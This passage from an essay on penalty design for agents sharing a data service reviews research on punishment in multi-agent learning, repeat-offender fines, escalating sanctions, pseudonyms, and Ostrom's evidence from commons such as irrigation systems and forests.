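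The punisher's cost mattered far more in *Emergence of cooperation under punishment* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which placed 10,000 learners on a square grid. Each plays a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get nothing, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 1.1 while the cooperator loses 0.1. The agents use Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's long-term value in each situation, here the number of cooperators nearby. With probability 0.2, a cooperator punishes all neighbouring defectors, taking a fine f from each and paying a cost c per fine.

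Without any punishment, about 47% of the agents cooperated. When the cost of punishing was low, cooperation rose smoothly with the fine. When the cost was high, small fines reduced cooperation almost to zero, and it stayed there until the fine reached a threshold, where it jumped. At a cost of 0.4, populations with fines of 0.60, 0.61 and 0.62 ended in near-total defection, while those with fines of 0.63, 0.64 and 0.65 reached a high level of cooperation.

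The payoffs for a single round help to explain the jump. Defecting earns an agent 0.1 more per neighbour, whatever that neighbour does. Each cooperating neighbour takes an expected 0.2f from a defector, while a cooperator spends an expected 0.2c on each defecting neighbour. If the payoffs from the four games add up, an agent with k cooperating neighbours does better in that round by cooperating when

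k(0.2f − 0.1) > (4 − k)(0.1 + 0.2c)

With a fine of 1 and a cost of 0.4, this requires three cooperating neighbours. With a fine of 0.6 it requires all four, and with a fine below 0.5 it never holds. The calculation does not predict the exact threshold because it ignores future rounds, which these learners do value (otherwise none would cooperate without fines). But it shows why the fine works only where cooperators are already common. Cooperators enforce the norm, so when they become scarce, the penalty for defecting shrinks and the burden on each remaining cooperator grows.

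The outcome can therefore depend on history. For some combinations of fine and cost, the same settings led to high cooperation in one run and almost none in another. With the fine fixed at 1, Zhao and colleagues raised the cost of punishing step by step and then lowered it, and cooperation at a given cost differed depending on whether the cost was rising or falling. In the runs that recovered, small clusters of cooperators survived an initial decline and then expanded. If punishing lowers cooperators' own payoffs, they may die out under a schedule that starts with a weak fine before the fine increases, although the study did not test changing the fine during a run.

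The two sets of results differ mainly in who bears the cost of punishing. In the analysis of APC, all agents bear it whether or not they contribute, so it cancels out of the decision to contribute. In Zhao and colleagues' grid, only cooperators bear it, which makes cooperating less rewarding. An operator that collects fines itself, as the data service does, avoids putting that cost on cooperators.

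In *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets*, Chica, Guo and Lerman (2024) simulated two platforms that each served buyers and sellers and set prices by Q-learning. Each platform saw only the previous round's prices. The platforms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, especially when users gained a lot from the presence of other users. To counter this, the study added an external penalty term to the learning rule. According to Idowu and colleagues, the penalty applies when a platform's price exceeds the market average, and collusion dropped sharply as the penalty increased, approaching zero at large penalties.

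No one had to pay to impose this penalty, and weak penalties did not backfire at any level. But the design could hardly have shown that a penalty was excessive. The platforms chose from a list of prices that ran from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the collusive one. They could not cut their service or leave the market, as a real seller facing a large penalty might.

### Adjusting penalties while the system runs

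An operator seldom knows in advance where the threshold lies. Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira, in *Adaptive Deterrence Sanctions in a Normative Framework*, let the system search for it. Their simulated agents sign contracts made up of obligations, and each obligation carries a fine that starts at zero. After every step, the system raises the fine by 0.1 if violations exceeded a tolerated number and otherwise lowers it by 0.01. With N agents, of which x had to decide whether to fulfil the obligation, the tolerated number is

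2TN / (1 + e^(−5x/N)) − TN

where T is 0.1. Among 10,000 agents, the system tolerates about 987 violations if all of them faced the obligation and 25 if only 100 did. The fine responds to the conduct of the whole population, so an agent's own record makes no difference to what it pays.

In runs of 1,000 steps with 10,000 agents, the fines rose and then settled, fluctuating slightly because the system kept trying lower ones. In one contract, agents that looked ahead broke the first obligation because they expected their partners to break a later one. Once the system had set high enough fines on the later obligations, it no longer needed fines on the earlier ones.

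The system keeps trying to lower fines because high ones can discourage agents from signing. Every agent must be able to pay, so higher fines require larger deposits, which some agents can't afford and others won't risk. In the simulation, an agent signs only if the highest fine it might face is at most 10R/(1 − R), where R is its tolerance for risk. After signing, it honours an obligation if it would gain no more than 10A/(1 − A) by breaking it, where A is its concern for others. Both traits are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The next table shows what these rules imply for a contract with one obligation that costs 10 to fulfil, assuming that agents compare only that cost with the fine and that the two traits are independent.

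| Fine | Agents that refuse to sign | Signers that violate | Agents that sign and comply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 33% | 33% | 44% |
| 8.9 | 47% | 10% | 48% |
| 10 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 20 | 67% | 0% | 33% |

A fine of 10 ends all violations, but no more agents sign and comply than with no fine. A higher fine only drives agents away. This follows from assuming that an agent considers the highest fine even if it intends to comply. The assumption is harsh, but it makes sense for agents that may break an obligation by accident. The adjustment rule counts violations but not contracts that agents declined to sign, so an operator who uses it should also track activity.

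Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, in *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, questioned the more basic assumption that fewer violations are always better. They simulated cars on a ring road with a speed limit and a minimum distance between cars. The goals were short trips and few halted cars, and obeying a norm might help or hinder them depending on traffic density and obstacles. They used data from the running simulation to train a Bayesian network (a graph of linked conditional probabilities) to estimate how likely the goals were to be met when drivers obeyed each norm and when they broke it.

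The simplest of six strategies raises a sanction if obeying the norm makes the system's goals more likely to be met, and lowers it if violating the norm does. The most precise strategy also estimates how much each norm's violation rate has to change, considering all the norms together. Both need an estimate of what drivers are willing to pay. The drivers had fixed preferences and did not learn. With four types of driver in equal numbers, a sanction of 1 left at most half of them with a reason to violate, a sanction of 2 left a quarter, and 3 left none.

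Across twelve experiments, each with 256 possible settings, the precise strategy needed at most about 12 revisions on average to find a setting that met the goals. The other strategies averaged up to 52 in the hardest experiment, where only 3 settings met the goals. Dell'Anna and colleagues state that a random search would explore 98.8% of the settings there, but this is far too high. Trying the settings in random order would find one of the 3 after 257/4, or about 64, attempts on average. The precise strategy is still roughly five times faster than random search.

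The method assumes that the estimates of drivers' preferences are accurate and that those preferences do not change, which is a strong assumption for agents that learn. Its sanctions vary with traffic conditions but not with how serious the offence is. A car slightly over the limit receives the same sanction as one far over it, and after one sanction a car can break the same norm for the rest of the lap without being sanctioned again.

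### When a penalty drives learners away from useful actions

Idowu and colleagues warn that harsh sanctions against collusion could make agents so cautious that they give up legitimate cooperation too. The clearest model of how this can happen is the "penalty game" that Claus and Boutilier studied in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (1998). Two agents choose at the same time and receive the same reward. The penalty is for failing to coordinate rather than for a violation, but it is easy to restate as a fine.

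Suppose two clients of the data service can download a large file together by following plan X or plan Y. If both choose the same plan, each gains 10 credits. If one follows X and the other Y, their requests collide and exceed the quota, and each client pays a fine F. They can also do a small job together for 2 credits each.

| | Partner: plan X | Partner: small job | Partner: plan Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
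| Plan X | 10 | 0 | −F |
| Small job | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Plan Y | −F | 0 | 10 |

Two agents that agree on a plan never pay the fine, however large it is. But learners have to find that agreement by trial and error. After each round, an agent moves its estimate Q of the chosen action a little towards the reward r it received:

Q ← Q + λ(r − Q)

where λ is the learning rate. Early on, the partner chooses almost at random, so plan X returns (10 − F)/3 on average and the small job returns 2/3. If F is larger than 8, the small job looks better. With a fine of 20, the averages are −3.3 and 0.67. Both agents then drift towards the small job, and once the partner is doing it, any attempt at plan X earns nothing. The agents also explore less as they learn, so they become less and less likely to escape.

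Claus and Boutilier varied the penalty from 0 to 100 and ran 100 trials at each setting. Agents reached one of the two best outcomes less often as the penalty grew, and with a penalty of 100 they were virtually certain to settle on the safe outcome. The published curves are for agents that observe each other's choices and estimate the value of every combination, but Claus and Boutilier report the same general pattern for independent learners, which see only their own actions and rewards. Knowing the value of every combination did not help the observing agents much, because they still judged each action by their partner's past choices.

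The first remedies made agents more optimistic. If an agent values each action by its best possible result, the penalty no longer deters it, but X and Y are both worth 10, so the two agents keep failing to match. With a penalty of 10, agents reached a best outcome every time when they weighted each action's best result by the probability that the partner would make the matching choice. Using a mixture of the best possible and expected values worked as well, and the agents lost less while learning. Both methods require an agent to see what its partner does.

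Later algorithms help independent learners by giving less weight to bad results. Hysteretic Q-learning uses a high learning rate when a reward is better than expected and a low one when it is worse. Lenient learners ignore many low rewards at first and fewer as training goes on. Both give the partner time to settle before its mistakes lower the estimated value of a good action too far.

The same forgiveness weakens deterrence, because the learner can't distinguish a fine it deserves from one that its partner's exploration caused. Suppose an agent gains 15 credits from exceeding its quota and faces a fine of 80 credits with a detection rate of 0.25. An ordinary learner's estimate of the value of exceeding the quota settles around 15 − 20 = −5, so it stops. A hysteretic learner with learning rates of 0.1 for outcomes better than its estimate and 0.01 for worse ones settles around 12.4, so it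 continues. The fine would have to exceed 465 credits to deter the hysteretic learner, compared with 60 for the ordinary one. An operator that doesn't know how its clients' software learns could therefore set a fine that deters some agents from useful work and has little effect on others.

The penalty game gives a reason to start with a mild fine, since a fine that stayed small until the agents had found a plan would do less damage. The grid results suggest the opposite, because enforcement there reduced cooperators' payoffs even while it was too weak to work. Neither study tested a penalty that grows during training.

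Agents can also produce excessive punishment on their own. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, designed agents that learn norms by watching who punishes whom. Each agent trains a classifier on public events in which one agent could punish another, counting punishment as disapproval and holding back as approval. The agents also have a built-in motive to punish whatever the group seems to disapprove of, which amplifies patterns that arise by chance early in learning. In two collective action problems, the agents converged on useful norms and earned more, though Vinitsky and colleagues note that norms need not be beneficial.

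In the Coin Game experiment in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, two agents of this type converged on a norm of punishing every action. Neither learned to collect coins, and their total return was very low. The design makes this outcome easy to reach because, when both agents punish everything, the record contains no approvals. The classifier therefore marks every action as disapproved, and each further punishment earns the internal reward for agreeing with the group.

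The study attributes the failure to the internal reward for punishing, which the agents pursued instead of coins. Expecting a penalty would not explain why they stopped collecting, because a penalty that follows every action equally gives no reason to prefer one action to another. Another method that rewarded agents for punishing did worse than plain independent learners in the other three games, because its agents also pursued that reward. APC gives its agents no reward for punishing and deducts reward when they do, so an APC agent gains from punishing only if it changes what others do.

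## Penalties that rise with each repetition

Under the harm-based fine f = h/p, an agent pays 20 credits whenever the data service catches minor overuse that cost the others 5. The agent's tenth violation slows the service as much as its first, so the same fine is right for both. A surcharge for past violations would only stop overuse worth more than the delay it caused. A fine above g/p leaves no role for a record either, because an agent that it deters never commits a second violation. Most legal systems nevertheless punish repeat offenders more heavily, including for theft, tax evasion and breaches of environmental rules. In *A Note on the Optimal Punishment for Repeat Offenders*, Emons (2001) describes this practice as still a puzzle for economists.

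### What a record reveals

An offender's record may carry information that the enforcer can't observe directly. Polinsky and Rubinfeld (1991), in *A Model of Optimal Fines for Repeat Offenders*, split the gain from an offence into an acceptable part, which society counts as a benefit, and an illicit part, which it does not. For example, getting to a hospital sooner by speeding is an acceptable gain, while the thrill of endangering others is an illicit one. The authority wants to stop people whose acceptable gain is smaller than the harm, but it can't observe either part, and people decide whether to offend based on the sum of the two.

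In their numerical example, the offence does $7,500 of harm and the authority detects every case. Each person's acceptable gain is $5,000 or $10,000 with equal probability and can change between the two periods. Half the people have a permanent illicit gain of $15,000, and the other half have one of $25,000. The authority wants to stop someone with the low acceptable gain and the high illicit gain, who gains $30,000 in total, but not someone with the high acceptable gain and the low illicit gain, who gains $25,000. Any single fine large enough to stop the first person would also stop the second.

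A fine of $20,000 to $25,000 for the first offence and $30,000 to $35,000 for the second yields acceptable gains minus harm of $1,875 per person over the two periods, compared with $1,250 under either a low or a high flat fine. The improvement comes partly from people with the high illicit gain, who hold back in the first period when their acceptable gain is low, because an offence then would raise the fine for the next one. As a result, the share of first-period offenders who have the high illicit gain falls from two thirds under the low flat fine to half under the rising fine. Half is also the share in the whole population, so a first offence no longer helps identify people with the high illicit gain.

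The result reverses if the acceptable gain is permanent and the illicit one varies. A second offence then tends to come from someone with a good reason, so fines should fall with repetition. With the same figures, fines of $34,000 and then $24,000 yield $1,562 per person, while rising fines yield $625. If both gains are permanent, or both vary, a flat fine is best.

The data service could have clients of either type. One client might exceed its quota to slow down a competitor, a motive that persists from round to round. Another might have a permanently heavy workload, so its growing record would suggest that its quota is too small. Their log entries would be identical, so the service would have to find out why a client keeps exceeding its quota before it could justify a surcharge.

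Experience can also change the chance of detection. Mungan (2010), in *Repeat Offenders*, argues for heavier repeat penalties when offenders learn to evade detection. If practice cut an agent's chance of detection from 0.25 to 0.1, the harm-based fine for minor overuse would have to rise from 20 credits to 50. But an enforcer may watch known offenders more closely. If that raised the chance to 0.5, the fine should fall to 10. Polinsky and Rubinfeld mention both possibilities, and a service that logs requests by client can easily monitor known offenders more closely.

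A record can strengthen deterrence even if it reveals nothing about the offender. *On Offense History and the Theory of Deterrence* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) points out that an offender who expects heavier penalties later loses more from a conviction now. Under the escalating schedule 6(1 + n), each entry adds 6 credits to every later fine. If an agent expects four more fines, its first flag therefore costs it 30 credits, 6 immediately and 24 later. The added deterrence helps only where the ordinary fine is too low to deter, and only if the agent takes future fines into account. A reinforcement learning agent can learn that a flag raises later fines only if it can observe its own record, and an agent in its last round loses just the 6 credits.

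### Counting strikes

The case for leniency towards agents flagged for the first time is that some of them did nothing wrong. The table uses the data service's rates of false flags (0.02 per round) and detection (0.25) to show how likely three agents are to collect flags over 20 rounds. One agent always complies, one violates at random in a quarter of the rounds, and one violates in every round.

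| Flags in 20 rounds | Always complies | Violates in a quarter of rounds | Violates in every round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 or more | 33% | 80% | 99.7% |
| 2 or more | 6% | 47% | 98% |
| 3 or more | 0.7% | 20% | 91% |

Suppose one of the ten agents violates in every round and the other nine comply. A one-strike rule, which imposes the full penalty at the first flag, penalises three of the nine compliant agents on average, so only about a quarter of the penalised agents are violators. A two-strike rule, which begins with a warning, raises that share to 64%, and a three-strike rule raises it to 93%.

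Requiring more strikes delays the penalty. The habitual violator commits four violations on average up to and including its first flag, eight up to its second and twelve up to its third. Since each violation costs the other agents 5 credits, requiring one more strike costs them another 20 on average. A three-strike rule also misses four out of five agents that violate in only a quarter of the rounds.

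Chu, Hu and Huang (2000), in *Punishing repeat offenders more severely*, count wrongful convictions as a harm to society. As Emons summarises their model, an authority can lower the penalty for a first offence and slightly raise the penalty for a second without weakening deterrence. This reduces the harm from wrongful convictions, because an innocent person is less likely to be wrongly convicted twice than once.

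In the data service, a flat fine of 12 credits costs the habitual violator an average of 60 credits over 20 rounds and a compliant agent 4.8. If the first flag brings only a warning and each later one a fine of 15, the violator still pays 60, but the compliant agent's average loss drops to 1 credit. With two warnings and fines of 20 after that, the violator pays about the same and the compliant agent loses only 0.15. Escalation is clearly better here, at least when the violator never changes its behaviour.

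How much bad luck should a long record excuse? Rubinstein (1979), in *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses that May Have Been Committed by Accident*, studied an act that occurs with probability α even when a person tries to avoid it. The court sees the act but not the intention. If the situation arises only once, the court must either punish accidents or leave deliberate offences unpunished. If it recurs indefinitely, the court can punish an act in period t + 1 only when the share of earlier periods with such an act is greater than

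α + √(2kα(1 − α) · ln(ln t) / t)

where k is any number above 1. The second term is a margin for bad luck, and it shrinks as the record grows longer. Under this rule, the court punishes a person who never offends deliberately only a finite number of times, and deliberate offences can't raise anyone's long-run average payoff.

On the data service, a false flag corresponds to an accident, so α is 0.02. With k at 1.1, the service would tolerate 1 flag in 20 rounds, 4 in 100 and 29 in 1,000. A compliant agent receives an average of 0.4, 2 and 20 false flags over those same periods.

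Rubinstein also shows why the margin has to shrink, but not too fast. If the service always allowed 3 percentage points above the false-flag rate, an agent could violate in one round out of eight indefinitely, because only about 4.9% of its rounds would be flagged, just under the 5% limit. With no margin, chance would keep pushing compliant agents over the limit, and the service would never stop fining them. The proof concerns averages over an infinite future and sets no limit on what an agent can gain in its first hundred rounds, so the strike table is a better guide for short-lived programs.

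### The case for falling penalties

Emons argues that penalties should instead fall with repetition. In his model, an agent can commit the same offence in each of two periods and gains b each time. The authority wants to prevent both offences with the lowest possible detection rate p. The agent spends its gains before the authority can seize them, so its fixed wealth W must cover both fines, s₁ for a first detected offence and s₂ for a second. A higher second fine therefore means a lower first one.

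The agent pays s₂ only if the authority catches it twice, which happens with probability p² at most. Wealth reserved for the second fine therefore deters less than wealth used for the first. As the second fine falls, the agent's most tempting plan is to offend once and then repeat the offence only if the authority caught the first. That plan does not pay if

p·s₁ + p²·s₂ ≥ b(1 + p)

The authority can meet this condition at the lowest detection rate by taking everything the agent has for the first offence and nothing for the second. That rate is b/(W − b). For an agent with 120 credits that gains 15 per violation, fines of 40 and then 80 would require a detection rate of 37.5%. Two fines of 60 would require 25%, and a single fine of 120 would require about 14%.

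This schedule works well only if it deters everyone it is meant to deter. Emons grants that anyone who offends anyway will offend again, because the second offence carries no fine. The result also depends on offenders' wealth not being replenished. If the data service's clients earn new credits every round, the service can collect a full fine each time, and a high first fine no longer limits the second.

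Two later papers narrow the result further. Emons (2004), in *Subgame-Perfect Punishment for Repeat Offenders*, finds that an authority that profits from fines would keep its promise not to fine a second offence if the gain and harm from the offence are not too large. Otherwise, two equal fines are best. Emons, in *Escalating Penalties for Repeat Offenders*, adds accidental offences to the model. Penalties should then fall with each offence if the gain from offending is small and rise if it is large. In this version, rising penalties make honesty more attractive, because an honest agent seldom has more than one accident and so benefits from a low first fine. They do not make a life of crime less attractive.

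In a laboratory experiment with people, Anderson, DeAngelo and colleagues (2015, *Penalty Structures and Deterrance in a Two-Stage Model*) found that decreasing fines reduced risky behaviour more than increasing ones, even after accounting for the fine a participant faced at each decision. Participants also became more cautious after a conviction, although the conviction did not change their chance of detection. A program that only calculates expected costs would not show this added caution.

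### Setting the steps

The designer of an escalating schedule has to decide how much each entry on an agent's record adds to the penalty, how long an entry counts and whether its weight fades, where the penalty stops rising, and how an agent regains a clean record. An agent that knows these settings can exploit them.

An opening warning lets an agent violate without being fined until its first flag. Suppose an agent gains only 2 credits each time it exceeds its quota, so the flat fine of 12 deters it. If the first flag instead brings a warning and later ones a fine of 15, the agent can profit by violating until it is flagged, which takes four violations on average, and complying from then on. It loses the warning that would have covered its first false flag, but with 20 rounds left, that loss is only about 1 credit per violation, less than the 2 credits it gains.

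Small increases prolong the period in which violations are profitable. Under the schedule 6(1 + n), the fine reaches 60 credits, the level needed to offset a gain of 15, only after nine flags, or 36 violations on average. If each flag doubles the fine instead, from 6 to 12, 24, 48 and 96, the fine passes 60 after four flags, or 16 violations on average. But steep increases also raise the fines for compliant agents flagged by mistake. An agent with three false flags would be fined 48 credits for a fourth, compared with 24 under the gentler schedule.

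A memory window limits how long an entry counts. If flags expire after ten rounds and the first flag brings only a warning, an agent can violate until the service flags it, comply for ten rounds and start again. It then violates in about 29% of rounds and never pays a fine unless it is falsely flagged. A window of 40 rounds reduces the violation rate to 9%, but a compliant agent then has at least one false flag on its record 55% of the time, compared with 18% under the shorter window.

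When entries in an agent's record decay gradually, the agent has no expiry date to wait for. If an entry loses a tenth of its remaining weight each round, about a third of the original weight is left after ten rounds. The agent can still wait to violate until its record has faded enough for the next fine to be small. Waiting is also easier for software than for people, since an operator can pause one agent and run another in the meantime. Entries should therefore decay only in rounds when the agent makes requests.

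A cap protects unlucky agents from ruin, but an agent that has reached it no longer risks higher fines by violating again. If the fine stops rising at 30 credits and a violation therefore costs 7.5 credits on average, an agent that gains 15 from each violation will continue indefinitely. Without a formal cap, the agent's balance still limits how much it can pay.

Some schedules clear an agent's record after a run of rounds without a flag. Such a run is weak evidence of compliance when detection is poor. An agent that violates in every round has a 24% chance of going five rounds without a flag and a 6% chance of going ten. For a compliant agent, the chances are 90% and 82%.

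In Harrington's 1988 model, an authority moves agents between two groups with different inspection rates and fines, according to whether it last found them compliant. The prospect of moving between groups can keep agents compliant even when inspections are rare. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model with people and found that compliance changed less sharply than predicted. They attribute the difference to bounded rationality, meaning that participants did not work out the best response exactly. Software agents that learn by trial and error could also respond less sharply than predicted for the same reason.

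### Leaving the record behind

All of these settings assume that a record stays with the agent that earned it. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms*, examined what happens when people can easily change their identities on the Internet. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established members. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement sustains significantly more cooperation in a large population whose members meet at random, have finite lives and occasionally make mistakes.

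This is a problem for a schedule that starts leniently, because every new identity gets a fresh warning. On the data service, an agent that gains 15 credits per violation earns 60 on average before its first flag. If it can then rejoin under another name, it never reaches a real fine. To make this unprofitable, joining must cost more than 60 credits, which is g/p, the same threshold as for a flat fine. With two warnings, it would have to cost more than 120. The service could take the money as a deposit and return it to agents that leave in good standing, but a new client would still need the credits before making its first request.

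The seminar slides *Cheap Pseudonyms* describe three options for a community. It can distrust newcomers, which is inefficient, or trust them until they misbehave, which rewards those who misbehave and then change their names. It can also forbid anonymity, but some communities could not survive the loss of privacy. Privacy may matter less for software agents than for people, and an operator could tie each agent's record to the company behind it. The company could still register a new subsidiary, but that takes more effort than renaming a program.

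Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2018) avoid records altogether in *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*. They assume that a system may be unable to collect fines from agents that can leave and return under a new identity. In their main example, an agent pays one token to submit a posting, and other agents earn tokens by finding submissions that break the rules. The system discards these submissions before they appear, and the violator can't recover the token by leaving. This arrangement can catch all accidental violations, and it can make deliberate ones as rare as the designer likes but can't eliminate them. Because it works largely by prevention, it suits only violations that another agent can recognise before they do harm.

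### Mild signals as a first step

The first response to a violation need not penalize the agent directly. *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) simulated a pandemic in which 100 agents moved between home, a park, a café and a clinic. Infected agents were expected to stay out of public places. A healthy agent could respond to a violation by forcing the infected one into quarantine, warning it of the penalty it risked, or giving a hint, such as behaving coldly towards it. The agents used Q-learning and treated a warning as half of an actual sanction and a hint as 30% of one.

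In every society with enforcement, 38% of the possible reactions carried some signal. In the penalty society, all of these signals were quarantines. In the hint society, 20% of the possible reactions carried quarantines and 18% carried hints, so the total weight of the signals was about a third lower than in the penalty society. The final results below are averages over 20 runs.

| Society | Infected agents staying home | Vaccinated | Deceased | Goal satisfaction |
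| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No enforcement | 61% | 82% | 41% | 0.19 |
| Quarantine only | 96% | 37% | 20% | 0.26 |
| Quarantine and messages | 95% | 35% | 21% | 0.26 |
| Quarantine and hints | 99% | 94% | 2% | 0.31 |

Replacing nearly half of the quarantines with milder signals did not appreciably reduce compliance in either society. The much lower death rate with hints is harder to interpret. Compliance with the norm rose only from 96% to 99%, whereas vaccination, which the norm did not require, rose from 37% to 94%. Agents in the hint society also received internal rewards, similar to guilt and pleasure, that agents in the penalty and message societies lacked. In another society, agents had these feelings and expressed emotions but did not read the emotions as signs of a coming penalty, and 29% died. The benefit therefore seems to depend on agents treating a hint as a forecast of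 a real sanction.

All signals in the simulation were honest, and an agent that ignored a hint did not face a heavier response the next time. The study therefore supports using mild signals alongside penalties, but it did not test them as the first step in an escalating series of responses.

### Exclusion as the last step

Escalating schedules often end in exclusion, which can hurt the agents that impose it. Blackledge, Papaoikonomou and colleagues simulated this problem at Imperial College London with a survival game, described in *Incentivising Participation With Exclusionary Sanctions*. Ninety agents, divided equally into selfless, collective and selfish types, try to pass through 60 levels, each guarded by an enemy. In each round of battle, an agent can attack, defend or cower. Cowering restores some of its strength but leaves the fighting to others. After a victory, the group shares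 out weapons, shields and potions, which are always in short supply.

The agents vote on a rule that says who must attack or defend, depending on attributes such as health and stamina. They also elect a chair, who can exclude rule-breakers from the shared equipment for a number of levels. The study compared three ways of setting the length of an exclusion:

- A fixed exclusion lasts equally long for every offence.
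- A health-adjusted exclusion becomes one level longer for an unusually healthy offender and one level shorter for an unusually weak one.
- A graduated exclusion grows by one level with each repeated offence, up to a maximum.

The simulation ran 30 times for each exclusion length from 0 to 10 and recorded the average level the group reached. With fixed exclusions, groups did best at a length of four levels, and at seven or more they did about as badly as with no exclusion. Health-adjusted exclusions also worked best at about four levels but did better than fixed ones when the starting length was short. With graduated exclusions, survival improved until the maximum reached about five levels, then stayed flat as the maximum rose to ten.

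Some exclusion helps because agents that cower waste the equipment they take. Long exclusions leave too many agents without swords and shields, so the group deals less damage and can absorb less of it. The enemy's strength roughly triples over the game, which makes the loss worse with every level. An excluded agent can recover only by cowering, which may count as another offence. The data service would face a milder version of this problem if it suspended agents whose work the others needed.

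Blackledge and colleagues conclude that graduated exclusion is the best strategy, but their results support a narrower claim, that a group using it can set the maximum length too high without much damage. This is useful when the group can't run trials to find the right length. At the best length, all three methods worked equally well. The comparison at longer lengths is uneven, because a setting of ten means ten levels for every offence under the fixed rule but only one level for a first offence under the graduated rule. An agent has to serve exclusions of one, two, three and four levels before it faces one of five, and agents hardly ever got that far, so raising the maximum beyond five changed almost nothing. The study measured survival, not the number of offences, so it does not show whether graduated exclusion made agents more willing to fight.

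In some runs, a newly elected chair cancelled the exclusions that the previous chair had imposed. This made long fixed exclusions less harmful by cutting them short, but made little difference under the graduated rule. It also gave agents another way to escape their records. Agents voted to remove a chair when too many of the agents they trusted had broken the rule, so a majority of rule-breakers that trusted one another could end their own penalties by voting the chair out.

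## Evidence from shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems

Farmers who share an irrigation canal face much the same problem as the agents that share the data service. Each gains by taking more than the rules allow, which leaves less for the others. Villages have written and applied penalty schedules for canals, pastures and forests for centuries, and the case for graduated sanctions rests largely on their records.

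### Ostrom's principle and the villages behind it

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom identified eight design principles common to long-lasting institutions for shared resources. The fifth is that people who break the rules are likely to receive graduated sanctions from other users or from officials who answer to the users.

Elinor Ostrom studied the irrigation system of Castellón in eastern Spain, where records of fines survive from the fifteenth century. She estimated that farmers there had about 25,000 opportunities a year to take water out of turn, while the records list about 200 offences a year, a rate of 0.8%. The true rate would be higher if some thefts went unnoticed. The fines were small compared with what stolen water could be worth in a dry season, so they are very unlikely to have met Becker's condition that the expected fine exceed the gain.

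Japanese villages appointed "detectives" to patrol their common forests and meadows. A detective could demand cash and saké for an ordinary offence. For serious offences, a village could ostracise a household and finally banish it. One detective caught a group of villagers cutting poles before the official opening day. They needed the poles to support their vegetables, feared losing the crop, and argued that the village headman had set the date too late. Their penalty was a donation to the village school instead of the usual saké.

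Ostrom explains mild first penalties by arguing that most people in such a community follow a rule as long as they believe most others do. An offender learns from a small fine that the monitors notice violations. Everyone else learns that the rule is still in force, so they can keep complying without feeling exploited. A large fine could also leave people who broke the rule in an emergency resentful and less willing to comply afterwards.

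Only part of this applies to programs. An agent that just compares its gain with the expected fine ignores whether others comply, so a small first fine only gives it less reason to avoid a first violation. But the argument about emergencies doesn't depend on human psychology, since an agent can also have an urgent job. Leniency also makes sense when violations are rare, because most flags can then fall on compliant agents. If the data service's agents exceeded their quotas in only 0.8% of rounds, its 25% detection rate and 2% false-flag rate would mean that about nine in ten flags were false.

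### The review of 91 studies

Ostrom derived her principles from her own cases, so testing them required other cases. In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) collected 91 studies published after her book and rated each from 1 to 5 by how strongly it supported the principles as a whole. The average was 3.73. Purely theoretical studies averaged only 2.33, while each type of empirical study averaged 3.5 or more, so most of the criticism came from theoretical work.

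Cox and colleagues tested individual principles on 77 cases described in the more detailed studies. They coded a case as a success if its author reported good long-term management of the resource, and as a failure if the author reported a clear breakdown. They also coded whether the conditions for each principle were present or absent, and left the entry blank if the evidence was unclear. Where their reading of a case differed from its author's, they followed the author. For graduated sanctions, 36 cases had codes for both the principle and the outcome.

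| Graduated sanctions | Successful cases | Failed cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present | 13 | 7 |
| Absent | 4 | 12 |

Of the communities with graduated sanctions, 65% succeeded, compared with 25% of those without. If sanctions and success were unrelated, a split at least this favourable would arise about 2% of the time. Graduated sanctions correlated moderately with success (0.40), while having monitors who were users themselves or answered to users correlated much more strongly (0.79). An earlier version of the review, *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust?* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomas, 2009), used 112 studies and a different coding method. It counted 40 results in favour of graduated sanctions and 8 against, a ratio of 5 to 1, compared with 2.3 to 1 in the later version.

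Neither version compares graduated penalties with flat ones, because a community without graduated sanctions might have flat fines, no fines, or fines that nobody collects. In one of the review's examples, three forest communities in Maharashtra, India, all had graduated sanctions on paper, but only the successful one applied them strictly. Reliable enforcement explains its success at least as well as graduated penalties do.

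Case selection is also a problem. Researchers choose which villages to study and what to write about them, and 60 of the 91 studies explicitly evaluated Ostrom's principles. An author who knows the principles may look harder for graduated sanctions in a community that is doing well. More than half of the 77 cases were left out of the comparison because the sanctions or the outcome were unclear. A community with graduated sanctions may also have good monitors and fair rules, and Cox and colleagues tested each principle separately, so their comparison can't isolate the effect of the sanctions.

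Causation can also run in the other direction. Cox and colleagues cite research on 95 forest communities in India, which found that villages hired guards and imposed fines more often when their forests were in poor condition. That pattern would make penalties look less effective than they are, so not all the biases favour Ostrom's argument.

Some communities seem to need few penalties. In the Nkayi district of Zimbabwe, people preferred to negotiate a consensus about water rather than impose sanctions. The village that managed its water best also stood out for its other joint activities, such as savings clubs and shared labour. An operator of software agents from many companies usually can't count on such ties.

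### Counting rules in European archives

Historical records can show how common graduated sanctions were in communities that lasted. In *Taking sanctioning seriously*, De Moor, Farjam and colleagues (2021) studied 24 commons in the Netherlands, Spain and England. They included only commons that had lasted at least 180 years and had made or renewed rules in at least three different years. They split the regulations into individual rules and recorded whether each rule carried a sanction and, if so, what type. They called a sanction differentiated if it depended on the circumstances, such as the time of day, or on the offender's status.

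| | Netherlands | Spain | England |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commons | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Average recorded lifespan | 332 years | 242 years | 154 years |
| Share of rule-making that involved sanctions | 42% | 45% | 79% |
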